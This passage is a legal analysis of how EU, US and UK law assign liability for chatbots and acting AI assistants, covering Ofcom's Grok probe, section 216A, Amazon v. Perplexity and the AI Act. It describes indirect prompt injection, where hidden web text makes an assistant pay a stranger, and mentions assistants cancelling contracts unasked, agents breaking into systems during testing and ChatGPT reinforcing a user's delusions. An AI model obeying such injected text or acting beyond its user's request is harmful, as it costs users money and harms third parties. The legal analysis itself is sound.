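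Ofcom has also described the sharing test in two slightly different ways. The main text of its February statement says that AI-generated images are in scope if they "can be shared" with other users of the chatbot, while a note to the same statement refers to content that users share with each other. Under the first version, a share button might bring every private image under the duties. The second fits the Act better, because other users cannot encounter an image while it stays in a private chat. But a service as a whole meets the test if it has a share button, even if nobody uses it.

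A company only has to act on content that passes these tests if it is also illegal or harmful to children. Many offences require a particular state of mind, such as dishonesty for fraud, and a language model has none that a court would recognise. According to Taylor Wessing, the Act makes clear that material from a bot can amount to an offence but does not settle whose intention counts. This matters less for sexual images of children, because possessing them is a crime whether a camera or a model made them.

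### The investigation of X

X is clearly a user-to-user service, because its users post for each other. Grok has a public account there, and people used it to create and share the images. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of such images spreading, done enough to prevent it, and removed the images quickly.

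The investigation also raises the question of whether users generated the images that Grok's account posted. Taylor Wessing argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated content, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. The Act's definition of a user also excludes the provider's staff and contractors when they are acting for its business. X could therefore argue that no user generated the images. Ofcom could reply that the person who uploaded the photograph and asked for the image was using Grok as a tool. That seems the better view, since otherwise a social network could escape its duties by having its chatbot post the images that users request.

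On 3 February, Ofcom explained why it was not taking the same action against xAI, which provides the standalone Grok service. The app might well be a search service, because Grok can search the web. Ofcom did not decide whether it was, but the answer would have made no difference for these images. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a version without clothes, the model produces a new image from it. The new image is not search content, because no search engine found it. If Grok had found an existing abusive image on a website and displayed it, the duties of a search service could have applied.

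Ofcom said that images a chatbot creates "without it searching the internet" are generally out of scope. A case is harder to classify if a user names a celebrity and the assistant looks up photographs before generating a sexual image. The search contributed to the image, but no one could have found that image by searching.

Three days after Ofcom's statement, it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. A person using the Grok app could therefore commit an offence that the Online Safety Act did not require xAI to make harder to commit.

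xAI was not beyond the reach of every regulator, however. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's statement. It is examining whether they processed people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Ofcom was also still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, since Grok can generate pornography. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, summarised the February statement as a decision that xAI was out of Ofcom's jurisdiction. That goes too far, because Ofcom ruled out only an investigation into how the app created illegal images.

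Ofcom's investigation of X has been slow. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom found that accounts without a confirmed adult age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to restrict. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It stopped examining X's duties to protect children without deciding whether X had broken them, and reserved the right to return to them.

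If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the remaining duties, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of 2026, but no provisional decision had been reported by early December. If the final decision goes against X, Ofcom could fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a service in the UK.

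### Section 216A

In February 2026 the government promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. To do this, it added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the clause is now section 216A of the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers make regulations covering chatbots, but does not regulate any chatbot by itself.

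The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explained the clause when ministers proposed it in March. Regulations can extend the Act to generative AI services it does not currently cover, and can exempt some types of service or set a threshold below which the duties do not apply. They can impose illegal-content duties similar to those search and user-to-user services already have, including reporting child sexual abuse material. They can also give Ofcom matching powers to demand information, write a code of practice and punish breaches. Foreign services are included if people in the UK can use them and they present a material risk of significant harm to those people from illegal AI-generated content.

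For the Grok app, such regulations could remove the need to show that anyone shared an image or found it through a search. xAI would have to assess the risk that its model produces illegal images and take steps to reduce it. Companies would no longer avoid these duties by leaving out search and sharing.

Ministers can use this power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI to commit or facilitate the Act's priority offences, a list of serious crimes. A chatbot that gives a child dieting advice likely to worsen an eating disorder, or that encourages an adult to depend on it emotionally, may do serious harm without producing anything illegal. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that the result is "a partial solution". She attributes this to the choice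 of a crime bill, since any new rule in it has to relate to crime. The builder would still have to rely on defamation law.

Rei-Anderson's more basic objection is that the existing duties require companies to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through their services. That makes sense for a social network, but an abusive image can harm its victim, and a conversation can harm the user, without spreading. He thinks simply extending the Act to chatbots might achieve little. It could also lead companies to monitor private conversations, or make it impractical for websites such as Hugging Face to offer thousands of models, because they would have to assess each one.

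The government partly anticipated this. Its memorandum acknowledged that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, and said the government wanted to write more tailored duties for them. But section 216A allows only duties that correspond or are similar to existing ones, so the government may not be able to move as far from the original design as Rei-Anderson would like.

### Should ministers be able to rewrite the Act?

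British lawyers call Section 216A a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they can't amend them. Woods told Yan that this power and a similar one in a bill on children's wellbeing and schools could together add about a third to the Online Safety Act. Parliament negotiated the original Act for years, and critics worry that companies will find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of legislators. Owen Bennett, who used to work on international online safety at Ofcom, fears that the public will trust the Act less if the minister of the day can alter it.

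The government argues that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long, and that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the law. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, accepts the need for speed and told Yan that the powers are not "a blank cheque" because they are tied to specific harms. Elena Abrusci of Brunel University considers parliamentary supervision extremely limited but points out that ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulation.

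Section 216A is limited to illegal content, so ministers can't use it to regulate whatever they dislike about chatbots. But the limit leaves them much more freedom to decide who has to comply and what compliance involves, and those choices will determine whether the duties work and what they cost. Members of Parliament can debate these choices but can only accept or reject the whole package.

The government had made no regulations under section 216A by the beginning of December 2026. On 8 December it opened a consultation on how to use the power, which runs until 26 January 2027, and it intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and are asking only how to close the gap. DCMS's *Government seeks views to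 help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the department responsible for online safety, says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, so the regulations might apply to much more than chatbots.

### The House of Lords' proposal for a criminal offence

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that, for adult users, the offence would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it would also have covered content that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, such as pornography and encouragement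 of suicide, eating disorders or bullying. Companies would have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

This proposal would have applied whether or not a chatbot searched the web or let users share its answers. It would also have protected children from some legal but harmful content, which section 216A cannot do. But nobody can guarantee what a language model will write. A regulator can ask whether a company took reasonable steps and order improvements if it did not, but a criminal court would have to decide whether a particular failure deserved punishment. Small developers might withdraw from the UK rather than risk punishment.

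The government preferred regulation by Ofcom and was expected to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons. In June, six weeks after the bill became law, the law firm RPC was still describing the offence as a proposal. The government's plans for chatbots currently outside the Act now depend on section 216A.

### Chatbots and under-18s

The government has dealt separately with some of the harms to children that section 216A does not cover. Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, and Ofcom found in November 2026 that children and adults use them for companionship. The government consulted the public on children's lives online, including restrictions on chatbots, until 26 May 2026, and ministers announced their decisions in two stages.

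In June the UK government announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said the UK would be the first country to do this. Teenagers can keep using general assistants, but providers will have to check that a user is an adult before enabling sexually explicit features. In July the government added that chatbots must impose breaks on users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

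These rules depend on what a chatbot is for and who is using it, not on whether it searches or shares. They therefore apply equally to a romantic companion that works only from its training and one with live search. The rule on breaks also addresses how long children spend with a chatbot, which a duty to remove illegal content cannot do.

But the ban on role-play depends on a product's main purpose, which can be hard to establish. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports criticism that the ban misses general companion apps, where users can create a romantic character themselves or become dependent on a character that is never explicitly sexual. A company could also describe a romantic product as a storytelling app.

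CMS, another law firm, also warns that teenagers may move to worse services. When Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, several smaller developers set up chatbots for them and advertised on social media. Such services are cheap to build and generally much less safe. CMS would like ministers to pay more attention to how companies design chatbots. It points to the Department for Education's standards for AI products in schools, under which developers should not imply that a chatbot has emotions, cultivate personal relationships with pupils, or use phrases such as "No one else will understand".

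## Who is responsible when an assistant acts instead of answering?

In the kitchen example, the assistant finally cancelled the builder's contract and paid another firm. The false claim about a conviction is a sentence, so a court can ask who wrote it. The cancellation is also text, but it harms the builder by ending the contract, however accurate and polite the wording. Submitting a form, placing an order or making a payment also has effects beyond the words involved. The rules on hosting, search and publishing allocate responsibility for information, so they rarely settle who is responsible for actions.

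Sending a message is an action, but the message's content can also do harm. If the assistant emails the builder's other customers and calls the builder a fraud, the accusation causes the damage, so it matters again who wrote it. For most actions, though, courts have to apply the ordinary law of contract, agency and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence).

### Can software bind its user?

AI companies often use the word "agent" for an assistant that acts. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot own property, owe duties or be sued. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the established American position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A user who cancels a contract through an assistant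 is therefore in much the same position as one who cancels it through an email program.

American legislators adopted a similar approach long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. An "electronic agent" under the act is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, and a program can also form one with a person. The user therefore can't escape an order just because nobody looked at it before the assistant placed it.

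Under these provisions, a contract can arise without human review, but they don't settle whether it binds a particular user. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any way. Proving this is easy if the user told the assistant to send the message, and much harder if the assistant did something nobody asked for.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations' trade law body, UNCITRAL, deals with this more directly. Article 7 attributes an automated action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing it. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change that. Article 8 protects the user in some cases where the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect the action. The model law is a template and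 has force only in countries that enact it. The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025, but they do not bind courts either.

### The cancelled contract and the wrong payment

The user told the assistant to cancel, so the cancellation is the user's act. The user's belief in a false story about a conviction doesn't change this, because the builder had no part in that mistake. Unless the contract or consumer law gave the user a right to withdraw, the user has broken the contract and may owe the builder the profit on the job.

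The user could then try to recover this money from the assistant company, whose false answer prompted the cancellation. The company will cite its terms of use. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to the AI company Perplexity that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Terms like these do not bind the builder, who never agreed to them, and consumer law may limit their effect on the user. In the UK, for example, a business cannot exclude its duty to provide a service to a consumer with reasonable care and skill.

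Now suppose the assistant also pays the deposit for the new kitchen to the wrong firm, one with almost the same name as the firm the user chose. If that firm has done nothing in return, the user can normally demand the money back as a mistaken payment. Getting it back is harder if the assistant also placed an order and the firm has already bought materials. The firm can argue that it received a normal order from the user's account and relied on it. That argument would be weaker if the order was obviously a mistake, such as an order for kitchen cupboards sent to a roofing company.

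The American statute's rule on errors probably won't help this user. Section 10 lets individuals undo a mistake they made while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, if they had no chance to correct it, report it promptly and have not benefited from it. The rule suits a customer who types 100 instead of 10 in an automated shop. This user typed the right name, and their own assistant made the mistake.

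The user has a better claim against the company. The company offered to carry out an instruction, but its software carried out a different one, which looks like a breach of contract or negligence. The company could reply that the instruction was ambiguous, or that the user approved the payment on a confirmation screen that showed the wrong name. Whether the screen was clear would then matter a great deal.

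The hardest case is an assistant that cancels the contract when the user asked only whether the builder was reliable. If a human agent had done this without permission, the cancellation would still bind a user who had made the agent appear to have authority. Here the builder received an email from the user's address and had no reason to doubt it. But a user who connected an email account for research can argue that they were not using the assistant "for that purpose". A sensible compromise would let the user withdraw the cancellation until the builder has relied on it, for instance by accepting another job for the same weeks. After that, the builder should be able to hold the user to the cancellation, and the user should be able to recover the loss from the company.

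### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading ruling on assistants that act concerns a different harm, entering a website against its owner's wishes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law in the United States, allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission, or beyond what was permitted, and obtained information from it. The claimant must also prove losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

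Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

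Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the August decision as the first by a federal appeals court on how the hacking law applies to such tools.

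The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The appeals judges took "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access were a crime, someone who asked the assistant to buy toilet paper might be an accomplice. Courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in favour of defendants, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. They rejected Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law for the same reason. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since part of it was that the assistant might not pick the best price or product.

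An older decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported the opposite conclusion. The same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The August judges explained that the earlier judges had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook. They also said that the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

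### Which person does the accessing?

The August decision makes the user responsible for the access, but a court could hold the company responsible on different evidence. The judges did not decide whether a company could control its assistant so closely that the company itself would be accessing the website. Cooley expects more legal risk for assistants that do not work through the user's computer. Wu points out that ChatGPT's agent uses its own virtual computer. If two people gave the same order to two assistants, a court might treat the user as the visitor in one case and the company in the other because the software ran in different places.

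Wu proposes that courts ask whom the assistant was acting for. They would presume that the company shares the user's right to enter a website while its assistant carries out the user's task. The presumption would fail if the company used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product. This test seems better than one based on the computer's location, which reveals little about who wanted the purchase. But it is harder to apply, because the website's operator never sees what the user asked for. Wu answers that the operator can examine the requests the website received and obtain the rest of the evidence in the lawsuit.

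If the assistant recommends a replacement firm for the kitchen because that firm pays the assistant company a commission, the company is pursuing its own interest with the user's money. Agency law requires someone who acts for another person to be loyal to them, and a court could apply that requirement to the company, though not to the software.

Copyright lawyers have argued for years about who is responsible when a customer presses a button on a company's machine. internetcases, a legal blog, notes that the company can still be responsible if it built the system specifically to produce the unlawful result, but places Perplexity closer to a neutral operator. In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, however, Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce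 tickets. Ticketmaster won even though the brokers were probably the ones operating the software. Amazon might similarly win against Perplexity on a theory other than hacking.

The user may also be liable. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that the decision shifts liability rather than removing it, and that websites now know they can target users. A demand letter might frighten most people, but suing customers is bad for business. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used Perplexity's assistant. The builder could likewise accuse the user of breaking its terms if its customer portal banned AI agents, but it would have to show what loss the breach caused.

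Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an appeal under the hacking law, but a trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to revive the order against Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.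 If Amazon can prove that the assistant works differently from what the judges believed, the August decision may not protect Perplexity for long.

The decision also does little to help companies whose agents broke into other systems during model testing, because no customer had directed those agents.

### Section 230, the DSA and the Online Safety Act

If an assistant sends a user's deposit to the wrong firm, Section 230 should not protect the company, because the user's complaint is about the payment and not about anything the company published. The company might reply that the assistant found the wrong account number in a third party's directory, so the claim is about the directory. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, that argument should fail if the company could have avoided the harm without monitoring other people's content, for example by comparing the payee's name with the user's instruction.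 Section 230 should protect the company if a user dictates a libellous email and the assistant sends it unchanged.

In the EU, a browsing assistant is an intermediary service when it stores the user's chats and passwords or searches the web for a kitchen firm. It is harder to classify when it clicks "cancel" in a customer portal. The company that provides the assistant is then a little like a carrier, because it passes on the user's decision. But assistants often choose the recipient or alter the message, which rules out the safe harbour for carriers. No safe harbour in the Digital Services Act (DSA) would excuse the company for paying the wrong firm, because that claim is not about information it carried or stored.

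The DSA has special rules for online platforms where consumers can buy from traders. Such a platform must collect traders' identity and contact details before they can sell there. It can also lose its safe harbour under consumer law if an average customer would think the platform was the seller. These rules do not fit an assistant that clicks through other companies' shops. They fit better if traders supply their offers to the assistant company and users complete the purchase in the chat, because the chat then works more like a marketplace. Wu notes that OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have built a standard for selling through AI agents in which the merchant remains the seller.

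The UK's Online Safety Act comes closest to regulating conduct. A user-to-user service must manage the risk of people using it to commit or facilitate priority offences, which include fraud. This duty depends on how people use the service, so it could cover an agent that sends hundreds of deceptive emails for a fraudster. Search services have no equally direct duty, since theirs mainly concern illegal content that people encounter in search results. An agent could therefore fall under the duty if it has group chats, but not if it lacks them, unless ministers extend the duty under section 216A. The duty would not apply to the kitchen deposit, because an honest mistake is not a crime.

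### When a web page gives the assistant instructions

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find another kitchen firm and pay its deposit. One page it reads contains text, hidden from human visitors, that was written to influence language models. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and sends the money to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read.

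This attack combines search and action. Someone else supplied the content, the assistant found it by searching, and the harm came from a payment.

| Person | Part in the payment | Best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the hidden text | Wrote the instruction | Did not personally make the payment | Used the assistant to commit fraud |
| Owner of the website | Stored the text, if a visitor posted it | Hosting safe harbour in the EU, Section 230 in the US | In the EU, must act once aware of it |
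| User | Asked for a different payment | Never agreed to this one | Gave the assistant access to the money |
| Assistant company | Ran the software that followed the text | Someone else wrote the instruction | Could have asked the user to confirm |

The author is the obvious culprit. The Ninth Circuit's view that a person stands behind the tool would suggest that the author, not the user, did the accessing, although the judges did not consider an attack of this kind. Wu's errand test supports the same conclusion, since the assistant was running neither the user's errand nor the company's. If the author is anonymous or abroad, the user and the company will argue about who bears the loss.

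In the United States, the company has a better Section 230 argument here than in most disputes over actions, because another person supplied the harmful text. The strength of that argument would depend largely on how the user framed the claim. A complaint that the company failed to detect hidden text on a web page comes close to demanding that it monitor other people's content. The user would do better to argue that the company let its software pay an unknown recipient without asking first, since that complaint doesn't call for such monitoring.

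The DSA requires very large search engines to consider how intentional manipulation of their service affects the risks they assess. The Commission could ask OpenAI how it protects ChatGPT's search function from hidden instructions, without deciding who should repay the user.

The British search duties fit less well, because only the software read the hidden text and the user never encountered it. If the assistant is also a user-to-user service, Ofcom could argue that a fraudster used the service to commit a priority offence, though the fraudster may never have opened an account.

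The company, rather than the user, should usually bear the loss. The user could not have seen the text, while the company can limit what its software does after reading an unfamiliar page and require confirmation before it pays anyone new. The company has a stronger case if the user switched off those confirmations after a clear warning. An innocent seller is better protected than either of them. If the hidden text had made the assistant order goods from an honest shop, the shop could say that it received an ordinary order from the user's account, and the user would probably have to pay for the goods or return them before claiming against the company.

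## Which harms fall between the categories?

The table shows how the law in each place applies to the five steps of the kitchen example when a builder wants to hold the assistant company responsible. "Ordinary liability" means that nothing shields the company, but the builder still has to prove a case under general law such as defamation, contract or negligence.

| Step | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
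| Stores the contract | Safe harbour | Safe harbour | Safe harbour; no safety duty |
| Searches for the builder | Safety duty; safe harbour disputed | Safe harbour for other people's pages | Safety duty for illegal content |
| Writes that the builder has a conviction | Ordinary liability; safety duty if it searched | Probably ordinary liability | Ordinary liability; no safety duty for a libel |
| Shares the chat by link | Safe harbour for the user's words only | Safe harbour for the user's words only | Safe harbour for the user's words only; safety duty for illegal content |
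| Cancels the contract and pays another firm | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability |

The British safe harbours come from regulations made in 2002, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, not from the Online Safety Act.

General law applies to everyone, whatever product they sell, so it may cover a harm that the laws on online services miss. A harm falls into a gap if no regulator can make the company prevent it and nobody who suffers it has a realistic claim. By that test, the builder is fairly well placed, at least when the assistant writes something false, but other people are worse off.

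### Emotional dependency

Suppose the user, who is lonely, keeps talking to the assistant after the kitchen dispute is over, and the assistant has saved notes about their life. A year later, the user spends several hours a day in the chat and has stopped seeing friends. Nothing in the conversation is illegal, and nobody else reads it.

Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* investigation into a vulnerable man whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. Its answers encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine, and he later said the crisis had nearly killed him.

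The closest EU rule requires very large services to assess and reduce risks, which for OpenAI include harm to minors and to users' well-being. Bassini argues in Il Sole 24 Ore that the Commission can now require safeguards for well-being inside the app, perhaps including an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger. This is the best argument that EU law addresses dependency, but it holds only if the duty covers conversations unrelated to search, which remains unsettled.

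The DSA bans online platforms from using interface designs that manipulate users and requires platforms open to minors to protect them, but neither rule applies to search engines. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* notes that the Commission has pursued Meta under the DSA over addictive design aimed at children. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, sees ChatGPT's designation as a search engine as a chance to examine its design in the same way. The Commission could try, but it would have to show that OpenAI had done too little about a risk, which is harder than proving it had broken a specific ban.

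A companion app with two million users and no search function would not even have that duty. The products most deliberately built to make users attached can therefore have the lightest duties under the DSA.

The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot trained to plead with teenagers who try to end a conversation might well break this rule, but one that is only patient, flattering and always available probably doesn't. The Act doesn't list loneliness by itself as a weakness. Since August 2026, chatbots must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, but most people who become attached to a chatbot already know that.

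Courts can deal with the worst cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died, are suing OpenAI in California, and Section 230 is a doubtful defence for text that a company's own model wrote. But negligence law mostly compensates injuries. English courts, for example, require a recognised psychiatric illness before they award damages for mental harm alone. Somebody who has lost two years of friendships but has no diagnosis will rarely have a claim anywhere. This milder harm is the main gap in the law, and it is probably much more common than the severe cases that reach court.

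### Political advice

In the EU, a request for a list of local candidates probably counts as search, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. In such a conversation, the assistant might tell the user that a candidate wants to close the local hospital when she has campaigned for years to keep it open.

When an assistant gives a voter a false account of a candidate's policies, hardly anyone can take legal action. The account is seldom defamatory, and the candidate will probably never hear of it. The voter has suffered no loss that a court could value in money. In the UK, the false claim is not normally illegal content, so the Online Safety Act's main duties would not apply even if the assistant had found it through a search. American law imposes no comparable duty, and the constitutional protection of political speech would make one difficult to write.

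The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive data, so a company whose assistant saves a note about how a user plans to vote generally needs explicit consent or another special justification. This restricts what the company may store about the user, but it does not make the assistant's voting advice more accurate.

A slight slant repeated in millions of conversations is a greater worry for an election than one wrong answer, which will not decide the result. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a search engine prompts people to look through several sources, while an assistant gives them one coherent answer, which may discourage them from comparing views. But a voter who would otherwise have read nothing might learn something from a careful answer.

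Nobody can settle that argument by reading a single chat, so a duty to assess risks across the whole service suits it better than a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty under the DSA includes risks to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that even researchers without official vetting, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. But private advice is not publicly accessible, and although researchers can ask ChatGPT the same question from a hundred test accounts, they won't see what it tells someone whose opinions it has been storing for a year.

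If the Commission reads its designation narrowly, the law barely covers political advice. Some people would want to keep it that way. Newspapers endorse candidates and friends argue about politics without a regulator checking whether they are balanced, and a government that supervises political advice could abuse the power. A duty to measure slant and publish the results would be less open to abuse than a duty to correct individual answers.

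### An image that nobody shares

Ofcom had difficulty with the Grok app because British safety duties apply largely to sharing and search. The EU has now dealt with much the same problem by regulating the product that makes the image.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Since 2 December, it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The Council of the EU introduced it in March 2026, and the Parliament proposed a similar one at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

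The ban covers apps that companies sell for this purpose. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it also covers a general system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A company is in breach if an ordinary request for a picture of a colleague without clothes works repeatedly and the company has done little to stop it. One user succeeding once with an elaborate trick would be weak evidence of a breach. It doesn't matter in either case whether anyone shares the image.

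Who enforces the ban may depend on who built the underlying model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the model, which should include Grok. National authorities supervise most others, such as a small undressing app that runs on another company's model. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

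The rule is narrow. It does not cover a forged passport, for instance, though criminal law punishes people who make or use one. It also does not compensate the person in the picture, who may never find out that the image exists. If she does find out, she may have a claim under data protection law, because the company processed her photograph. The exemption for purely personal activities sometimes protects the user but does not protect the company.

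In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It does not cover an image of an adult that stays on the user's phone, so the victim depends on state law. The EU has mostly closed this gap. The UK has made creating such an image a crime but has not yet written a matching duty for companies.

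### Harm from several lawful steps

The last kind of harm is the hardest to see in a table of functions, because each function can look fine on its own. Suppose the user once mentioned that a plumber had cheated them, and the assistant saved a note. It now searches for the builder and finds forty reviews, three of them bad. Because of the note, it concentrates on those three and quotes them accurately. The alarmed user tells it to deal with the problem, and it cancels the contract.

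The company is allowed to store the note and search the reviews, the quotations are accurate, and the user authorised the cancellation. Yet the answer would have been more balanced without the stored note, and the user might have taken more time to decide if the assistant had been unable to cancel.

The DSA's risk assessment comes closest, because it covers the design of a whole service and its related systems, and its list of risks includes consumer protection. That might help the user, but the builder isn't a consumer. Negligence law isn't divided by function either, so a judge could consider everything the assistant did. The user has a contract with the company and could argue that it provided the service carelessly. The builder has no contract with the company, and English and German courts rarely award a stranger damages in negligence for purely financial loss. English law lets people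 sue someone who deliberately persuades a customer to break a contract, but a company that has never heard of the builder has no such intention.

Whether the builder should have a claim is debatable. The builder would have had no claim against an anxious friend who read out the same three reviews. But a friend influences one customer, while the assistant's design could skew answers about every tradesperson with a few bad reviews. No regulator is clearly responsible for looking for that pattern.

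Other combinations are less of a problem for the law, at least in Europe. Suppose a user wants to find a former partner who has moved away. The assistant combines a running-club result, an employer's staff page and remarks the user made months ago, works out a likely address, and books a train ticket. Although each web page was public, the GDPR applies to the compiled profile as well as to its sources, so the company needs a legal basis for compiling it, and the former partner can complain to a data protection authority. UK law is similar, and stalking is a crime there. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the former partner's protection depends much more on the state.

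Lorente and Gardhouse regard a model's guidance on obtaining prohibited goods as a particular risk when the model also has browsing or other tools that connect it to outside systems. If a user then buys the goods, criminal law readily applies to the user. Whether it applies to the company depends on what the company knew and intended, and the company usually knows nothing about the individual purchase.

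### Does the AI Act fill the space?

The EU AI Act is the obvious candidate for filling these gaps because it regulates AI models and systems directly, regardless of whether a product is a host or a search engine.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. *Article 55* gives their providers four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

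A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The code singles out four risks: loss of control over models, cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

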